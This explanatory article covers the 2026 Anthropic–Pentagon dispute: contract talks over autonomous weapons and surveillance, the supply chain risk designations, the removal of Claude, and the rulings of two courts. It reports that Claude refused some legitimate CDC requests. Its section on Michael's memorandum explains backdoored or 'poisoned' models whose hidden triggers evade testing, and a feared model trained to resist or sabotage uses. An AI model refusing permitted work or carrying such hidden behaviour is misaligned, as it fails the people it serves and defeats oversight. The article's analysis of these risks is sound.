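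Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports a more dramatic version from people familiar with the administration. They said that officials asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would apply during a missile attack, and that Amodei told them to check with the company while the attack was under way. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said that it had offered a specific exemption.

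Both accounts may describe the same conversation. A company that offers to consider exceptions probably thinks it is being flexible, while a general hears that he must ask permission. The evidence favors Anthropic on what it formally proposed. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. But the Pentagon had a sound point about drafting. If a contract bans a use and only the supplier can waive the ban, somebody has to contact the supplier whenever an unforeseen case comes up. An exemption for missile defense does not remove that need in other cases.

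Michael also wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though the existing terms clearly permitted it. His evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software contractor. This appears to be the episode that newspapers connected with the US operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported on 15 February that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, the data company through which the Pentagon used Claude on classified systems.

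Anthropic told Axios that its discussions with the Pentagon had been about its general limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, not current operations. That doesn't fully address the claim, which was about a remark to a contractor. The government's filings don't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or just whether Claude could do the job. Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop the use, and the government doesn't dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that Anthropic had no objection to it.

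Someone at Anthropic probably did ask a question. A supplier might well want to know how its product performed, but in a tense negotiation the Pentagon could easily take the question as a warning. The question is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, because the company didn't interfere after asking it.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals as an example of Anthropic's product failing to do legitimate government work. Anthropic replied that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that the company had worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it knew. One email to the Pentagon described the issue as almost resolved. Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice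 or was unhappy with the solution.

The CDC case is the only one of the three in which Claude failed to do something the government wanted. It supports the worry about built-in guardrails, since a model that refuses a public health question could also refuse a military one. But it has little bearing on the contract dispute, because the refusals came from the commercial model's technical safeguards, and an "any lawful use" clause wouldn't have made Claude answer any more prompts. The CDC needed a differently trained model, which the Pentagon already had in Claude Gov.

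Judges have disagreed about how far facts like these can justify the penalties. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The meeting of 24 February and the threats

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there, and the government hasn't disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with the company. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He didn't say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

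Hegseth ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs. Under this option, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

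Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because they treated the company as a danger and its product as indispensable. Both could be true. Dependence on a supplier is most worrying when the customer doesn't trust it, and a government might sensibly want either to take control of such a supplier or to get rid of it. But one measure would have kept Claude in military systems and the other would have removed it, so the choice depended on whether the Pentagon thought Claude was safe to use. Hegseth seems not to have decided that when he made the threats.

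The threat of compulsion was also hard to reconcile with Parnell's denial. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon needed during any transition, subject only to the two bans. Forcing the company to supply Claude would therefore have gained the Pentagon the two uses it said it didn't want, and established that it could overrule a supplier. Officials may have thought that principle worth a fight, but the administration eventually chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

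Amodei refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic couldn't "in good conscience accede" to the request. Anthropic said that contract language it had received overnight made "virtually no progress" and looked like a compromise but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon responded publicly by calling Amodei a liar with a God complex.

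### The last drafts

The negotiators came closer to an agreement than their public statements suggested. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, citing the Atlantic, reports that Anthropic learned on the morning of 27 February that Hegseth's team was prepared to make an important concession on phrases such as "as appropriate". These phrases had softened the Pentagon's commitments in earlier drafts and would have let officials reinterpret them later. The central issue in the last hours was the bulk collection of data on Americans.

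If that account is right, surveillance was a bigger obstacle at the end than weapons. That would make sense, because both sides said they wanted people involved in decisions to use force, so they could at least look for wording. They disagreed about substance on bulk data, because current law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid. The Pentagon was also preparing its agreement with OpenAI by then.

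Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth had signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick reply and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He attached new contract language and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

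It is hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a likely saboteur while he was trying to sign a contract with it. He may have hoped for a deal that would let Hegseth withdraw the designation before it did much damage, and "running out of time" fits that reading. The designation may also have been meant to pressure Anthropic. Neither explanation requires a real fear of sabotage. However, "very close" was a negotiator's judgment, and Hegseth still had to approve any deal.

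Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 5 March, Amodei announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company saw no choice but to go to court. Three weeks later, some of his colleagues and advisers were still urging him and the Pentagon to revive the talks quietly. Sources on both sides thought this was possible, though Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses".

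## The supply chain risk designation and the removal of Claude

The penalties against Anthropic, which press reports often call a "blacklisting", included Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on military contractors and the formal designations. Each applied to different people and had different legal grounds.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

Trump gave his order on 27 February in a post on Truth Social. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again". Agencies that already relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Trump cited no law. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

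Hegseth's post on X, a little over an hour later, contained two orders. He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which still required paperwork. He also announced that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final, though the Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months.

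The designations of 3 March were narrower than either post. Hegseth made one under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, and another under Section 4713, part of a supply chain security law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. It took effect immediately and was permanent, though the company had 30 days to appeal to the department.

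Under Section 4713, Hegseth barred Anthropic from providing any goods or services to the department. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), an interim appeals court ruling from April, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun to remove Claude and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on defense work. Those contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it didn't receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

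### Section 3252 and Section 4713

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic (2026) cited in its petition to the appeals court. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes the statute as rarely used.

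| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | "Any person" may do similar things, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons | Information technology more generally, including cloud services |
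| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, with a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies acting first |
| Notice to Congress | Required, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | Required, but the agency can delay it in an urgent case |
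| Court | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | The D.C. Circuit directly |

The word "adversary" in Section 3252 fits a foreign intelligence service much better than Anthropic, a San Francisco company with a Top Secret facility clearance. Section 4713 covers "any person", so the Pentagon could use it without treating Anthropic as an enemy. It also covers more of the department's technology. Section 3252 probably doesn't cover an office portal for unclassified work, such as GenAI.mil.

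The 2018 law gives a supplier a chance to answer before the agency decides, but Hegseth used the shortened procedure for urgent cases. The Pentagon treated the exclusion as too urgent for a 30-day wait, but gave itself six months to remove the product. This would make sense if it was more worried about new versions of Claude than about the copies it already had, or if officials simply wanted to act quickly and couldn't do without Claude.

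By using both laws, the Pentagon forced Anthropic to fight in two courts, and a loss for the government in one left the other designation in place. In September, Michael called the D.C. Circuit case "the more important one" and that court "more of a national security-oriented forum" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### How far Hegseth's post exceeded the law

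Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but it gives him no power over military contractors' private business. For example, the statute doesn't stop a firm that delivers food to army bases from using Claude to answer emails from its supermarket customers. Under Hegseth's post, that firm would have had to drop Claude or lose its military work. Read literally, the ban also covered sales to Anthropic, so a cloud company with a Pentagon contract couldn't have rented it a server.

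The statute also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, make written findings and notify Congress before he excludes anyone. Hegseth announced his ban before the formal process had begun. Trump's order had a similar problem, since Section 3252 does not allow the Pentagon to exclude a company from other agencies' work.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity. They told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for civilian customers and other federal work, according to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*. A contractor could also use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. On this reading, the Section 3252 designation stopped Anthropic from being a formal supplier or subcontractor but allowed many contractors to keep using Claude.

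A contractor reading Hegseth's post in early March had no such assurance. Hegseth never withdrew the post, and at a hearing that month the government's lawyers refused to accept a court order blocking the ban. Several law firms warned clients that the measures could be far-reaching and suggested reconsidering their ties to Anthropic. The California court pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not awarding contracts to companies that ignored it. Such a company would have had difficulty proving why it had lost a bid, so dropping Claude was the safe choice even for work the law didn't cover.

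### Michael's memorandum of 2 March

The California court found only one analysis behind the Section 3252 designation, a four-page memorandum by Michael. He dated it Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later said that his office had taken over this work for AI after reorganizations in 2025. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic while assessing the company's trustworthiness.

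His most alarming claim was that AI models are "acutely vulnerable" to manipulation, and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt its red lines had been crossed. Anthropic has no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems once it has delivered the model, and the government never identified a technical way for the company to interfere. The fear would be reasonable for many commercial AI products, because the developer runs the computers and can cut off a customer.

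Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". If Michael had shown Anthropic his analysis before Hegseth acted, the company could have quickly corrected the mistake.

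Michael also warned of "drift", writing that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Engineers say a model drifts when it becomes less accurate, often because the data it encounters in use has changed since training. A deployed Claude model is static and doesn't learn from new data, so it can't degrade in the way he described. It can become out of date, but that happens to every supplier's models and is normally a reason to install a newer one.

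His warning about "hidden biases or backdoors" was harder to dismiss. Nobody found evidence of a backdoor in the sense of a secret way into the system, but the term can also mean a hidden behavior that a developer has trained into a model. Such a model might work normally until it encountered a particular phrase or situation, so testers who never triggered the behavior wouldn't notice anything wrong. Government lawyers eventually relied on this danger, which they called "model poisoning".

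The Pentagon and its cloud providers test new versions of Claude without Anthropic's supervision. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and human answers. These tests are probably better at finding ordinary faults than a deliberately concealed one. But the government presented no evidence that they were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon had also been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and it didn't claim to have found any.

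Even a real risk of poisoning didn't require such a broad exclusion. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept using the version it had already tested and refused any others until a replacement was ready. Neither Michael's memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to congressional committees discussed that option or any other less intrusive measure, although Section 3252 requires the letters to discuss such measures.

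Because the technical risks were much the same for every supplier, the case against Anthropic depended on its attitude. Michael said the risk grew in stages, starting with the contract terms and the company's alleged demand for an approval role, followed by its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its question about a military use of Claude. He argued that the contract terms alone gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

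That last step confuses refusal with sabotage. Sabotage depends on secrecy, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon and the public exactly which uses it wouldn't allow. The better argument is that Anthropic might be tempted to train its next model to resist uses it could no longer forbid by contract. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that in September the D.C. Circuit's majority found a fear of this kind reasonable. The argument still requires some reason to expect deception from Anthropic in particular, and Michael's evidence for that was thin.

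When the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, it said the dispute had been about "one fundamental principle", its ability to use technology for all lawful purposes (Fortune, 2026). That is a coherent reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but it has little to do with hidden code.

### Civilian agencies cut off access

Civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys products and services for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was ending all use of it. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

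On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. The Treasury announced its withdrawal on 2 March, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to the company.

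Few of these agencies, which included a housing regulator, would have had any part in using Claude for autonomous warfare. Their instructions contain little sign of separate risk assessments. Officials were following the president's order, as some of them said.

On 26 March, the California court blocked the two posts and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. It expressly left agencies free to choose another supplier by lawful means, so no agency had to start using Claude again. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, so it stayed in force.

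### The removal order and its changing deadline

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the department's offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The California court dates her memo 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* and Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) both give 6 March. The later date is more likely, since reporters at both organizations saw the document. It would put the deadline at 2 September, one day later than the court's date would.

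Davies issued a second memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies signed it a week after the California injunction. She was probably trying to turn the removal into an ordinary choice of supplier, which the injunction allowed, though the Pentagon didn't explain the change.

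The first memo also let offices ask to keep Claude beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work that directly supported national security operations. The Pentagon was therefore prepared to leave a supposed threat to national security inside some of its most important operations. This suggests that officials considered sabotage unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the threat was invented, since suddenly removing a tool during a war can be more dangerous than keeping it.

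Orders moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors in writing to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. It wanted the extra four weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

Finding Claude was a large part of removing it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor might use a scheduling or document program without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. The contractor has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs. If Claude is found, someone has to replace it and check that the program still works. Contractors had to report all this through an online form, so the department's knowledge of what remained depended partly on how thoroughly they had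 searched.

### Whether the Pentagon removed Claude

US forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order. It summarized long reports for analysts and helped staff organize logistics data and find gaps in supply, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, citing CBS News. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces used to identify and rank targets. According to McNamee, sources told the Washington Post that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was available. Trump's order allowed six months for the removal, so this use did not violate it, although headlines about use "despite" a ban suggested otherwise.

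In March, Pentagon users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). About six months later, on 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

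By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, confirmed that Claude had "already been replaced" and said there had been no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). The Pentagon seems to have finished the removal close to its revised deadline, about seven months after the designation.

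There is good evidence that Claude was removed, because a senior official, a news organization and the main contractor gave compatible accounts, but much weaker evidence that the removal went smoothly. Both Sankar and Michael had reason to describe it that way, since Sankar's company built Maven and sells customers the ability to switch between models, and Michael had ordered or defended most of what happened. Neither published figures on errors, delays or the labor involved. It is also unclear whether any office received an exemption or whether any contractor still has a product that contains Claude.

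The early warnings may still have been right. Users may have been estimating the time needed to replace Claude everywhere and get equally good results, while officials were counting the systems they had switched. A team can connect a new model to a program in days and then spend months rewriting instructions and checking answers, because two models often respond differently to the same prompt.

### The government and Mythos

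On 7 April, five weeks after the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" discussions about working together. According to news reports from around that time, which the California court cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

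The NSA, one of the country's most security-conscious agencies, is part of the Defense Department. If the reports are correct, it was installing Mythos, a new Anthropic model, while Hegseth's department was telling other offices to remove the old ones. That would be particularly awkward for the government's poisoning argument, because Mythos was the kind of new model the government said Anthropic might have altered before delivery.

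The collaboration has less contradictory explanations. An agency that runs a model on a separate computer to search for software flaws, and has specialists check what it finds, accepts far less risk than a commander who uses one to plan strikes. The NSA may also have judged that Mythos was too useful to give up. But both explanations imply that officials could manage the risk by controlling where and how they used Anthropic's models. The government submitted no evidence to the California court to explain the collaboration.

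In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Curi described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%. It put the total loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so most of the predicted loss would have come from other customers leaving.

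More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. Trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and companies that didn't know which rules applied to them.

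The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown. The D.C. Circuit also noted signs that the publicity had helped the company. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in Apple's App Store. He had said publicly on 5 March that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The judges still accepted that Anthropic faced some potentially significant losses that it couldn't recover even if it won.

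A fast-growing company can lose billions in possible sales and still sell more than it did the year before, so Anthropic's growth doesn't show whether it lost sales. The company forecast its losses while asking for an injunction, and it assumed that every measure would take full effect. But Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors were in effect for less than a month before the California court blocked them. The forecast losses in defense work are more likely to have occurred, because the Section 4713 designation remained in force and the Pentagon went on to remove Claude.

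## What the two courts decided

Anthropic won its case in San Francisco and lost the one in Washington. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, and she set aside the Section 3252 designation. On 25 September, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

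### Why Anthropic filed two cases

Companies usually challenge a federal agency's decision in a district court, where one judge hears the case and the losing side can appeal. In San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and Trump's order to agencies. It sued the Pentagon and 17 other federal bodies, but not Trump.

To challenge a Section 4713 designation, a supplier must instead petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days of receiving notice, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The law bars every other court from reviewing the decision, so Lin had no power over that designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation, not Trump's order or Hegseth's post.

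Anthropic claimed in both courts that the government had punished its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Both therefore had to answer similar constitutional questions about events from the same few days.

### The rulings of March and April

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case on 26 March. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, gives the date as 27 March, but Lin's later judgment gives the 26th. The appeals court's docket supports the earlier date, since Anthropic sent that court a letter about new legal authorities at 10:08 p.m. on 26 March, probably to report its victory. Lin rejected the government's theory for branding an American company a potential adversary, calling it "Orwellian", according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

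The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but didn't ask for an emergency suspension of Lin's order. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The administration reportedly let employees and contractors keep using Claude in the meantime. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* treats this as proof that nobody seriously feared sabotage. It is some evidence, but the government had less reason to hurry while the Section 4713 designation remained in force.

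Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend that designation. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

The order didn't settle whether the designation was lawful. When deciding whether to suspend a measure, a court also considers which side would suffer more while the case continues, and the judges gave great weight to the war with Iran. But they had already described Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That description foreshadowed their answer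 to the claim about speech.

The judges agreed to speed up the case and heard argument on 19 May. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Two days later the appeals court asked for further briefs, and in June it ordered another round, which Henderson opposed. Lin finished before the appeals court because of the extra briefing.

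Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The appointing president's party doesn't fully explain how the judges ruled, because Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, eventually sided with Anthropic.

### Lin's judgment on retaliation for speech

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties don't dispute any fact that matters. Her 59-page judgment begins with the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people or companies for speaking on public issues.

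Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was only about a contract and that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public importance, as the Supreme Court had recognized in *Janus* (2018), a case about public-sector union fees. Amodei had been discussing both his company's deal and the proper limits on the government's use of AI. The government didn't dispute that the penalties would deter speech.

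Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words to establish the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump had said it was trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this as a complaint about public pressure, because the private emails were respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process began made little sense except to make an example of the company. Michael's memorandum had also listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as increasing the risk.

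The government answered that a silent refusal would have led it to the same assessment. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had suffered no penalty until it refused the clause. Lin countered that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

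She also noted the government's newer argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. She took this as an admission that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the penalties by signing. That inference is doubtful, because on 24 February Hegseth had threatened to designate the company unless it accepted the clause. Her point about timing is also weaker than it looks, because the penalties came on the day of Hegseth's deadline as well as the day after Amodei's public refusal.

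Hegseth might well have designated a company that refused quietly. But the government had to prove that he would have, which was very difficult because a memorandum in the record gave press statements as a reason for the designation.

The government has more freedom to penalize its own employees and contractors for their speech than it has with the general public. In their cases, courts apply *Pickering* (1968) and weigh the speaker's rights against the agency's interest in doing its work. Lin held that *Pickering* didn't apply to Anthropic because the penalties covered every federal agency and even private business between companies. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to say whether the government could lawfully end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

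### Lin's judgment on notice and a fair hearing

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something a person has a legal right to. Damage to a person's reputation triggers this requirement only if it accompanies the loss of a legal right or benefit, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus". In a 1971 case, for instance, a state had allowed officials to post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbid shops to sell them liquor.

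Lin found that both parts were met because the designation labeled Anthropic an adversary of the United States and the three measures took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some contracts. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply first.

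In a real emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money if the government warned it of a freeze. Lin saw no comparable urgency here, because the Pentagon decides when to install each new version of Claude and could have waited. The missing hearing also mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to models already in use.

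The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin held that later remedies don't excuse the lack of advance notice unless the government has a strong reason for skipping it.

### Lin's judgment on the designation itself

Lin next considered whether Anthropic met the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as covering covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Senate report on the law supported her reading because it described counterfeit parts and malicious code.

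The government argued that courts should defer to its predictions about supply chain risk. Lin accepted the principle, but said that even the greatest deference couldn't justify the designation without some concrete reason to expect sabotage. Many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. If that were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the statute's limits would mean nothing.

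The government's one practical argument beyond distrust was that other contractors might still use Anthropic as a subcontractor even if the Pentagon stopped buying from it under ordinary procurement rules. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors. She was right about the memorandum, but those rules apply to suppliers that the government has formally suspended, debarred or proposed for debarment, or that have agreed to stay out. To keep Anthropic out of subcontracts, the Pentagon would have needed to use one of those procedures or write separate terms into its contracts.

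Lin also found procedural errors. Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees lacked the discussion of less intrusive measures that Section 3252 requires. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He didn't say that the intelligence office was unavailable or that anyone had changed the rules.

The government called these errors harmless. Courts accept that defense only when a mistake clearly made no difference. Lin wouldn't assume the errors had made no difference, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and Congress might have reacted differently to a proper explanation.

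Finally, Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis. She also thought the government's stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had announced the outcome on a Friday, and Michael supplied the justification the following Monday. She contrasted this with a 2022 Supreme Court case in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy it already wanted to end. The only earlier document in the Pentagon's file was a contractor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's threat, and it contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

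The government had also changed its explanation during the lawsuit, from interference with a running model to secret changes in a new one. Lin admitted Michael's friendly email of 4 March as further evidence of pretext, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

### The claims Anthropic lost and the orders Lin made

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. She found that the company had cited a few procurement laws only in passing and hadn't shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process, but she didn't rule that a president can never give such an order.

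Anthropic also lost some claims against particular agencies. Section 558 forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Lin found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken it. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had cut off or restricted Claude without making a final decision, so they won on this claim but lost on the speech and due process claims. The Federal Reserve, the Social Security Administration, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President won on every claim because Anthropic conceded that there was no evidence they had taken part.

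The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected it. She refused, because the errors were substantive and the government hadn't shown any harm from five months under her temporary order. She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the measures declared unlawful and set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies. A separate order would set the exact terms. She also denied the government a seven-day delay.

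Lin's ruling did not require anyone to buy Claude. She called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. This limited the ruling's practical benefit to Anthropic, since the Pentagon was already moving its work to other models.

### The appeals court's decision of 25 September

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under Section 4713.

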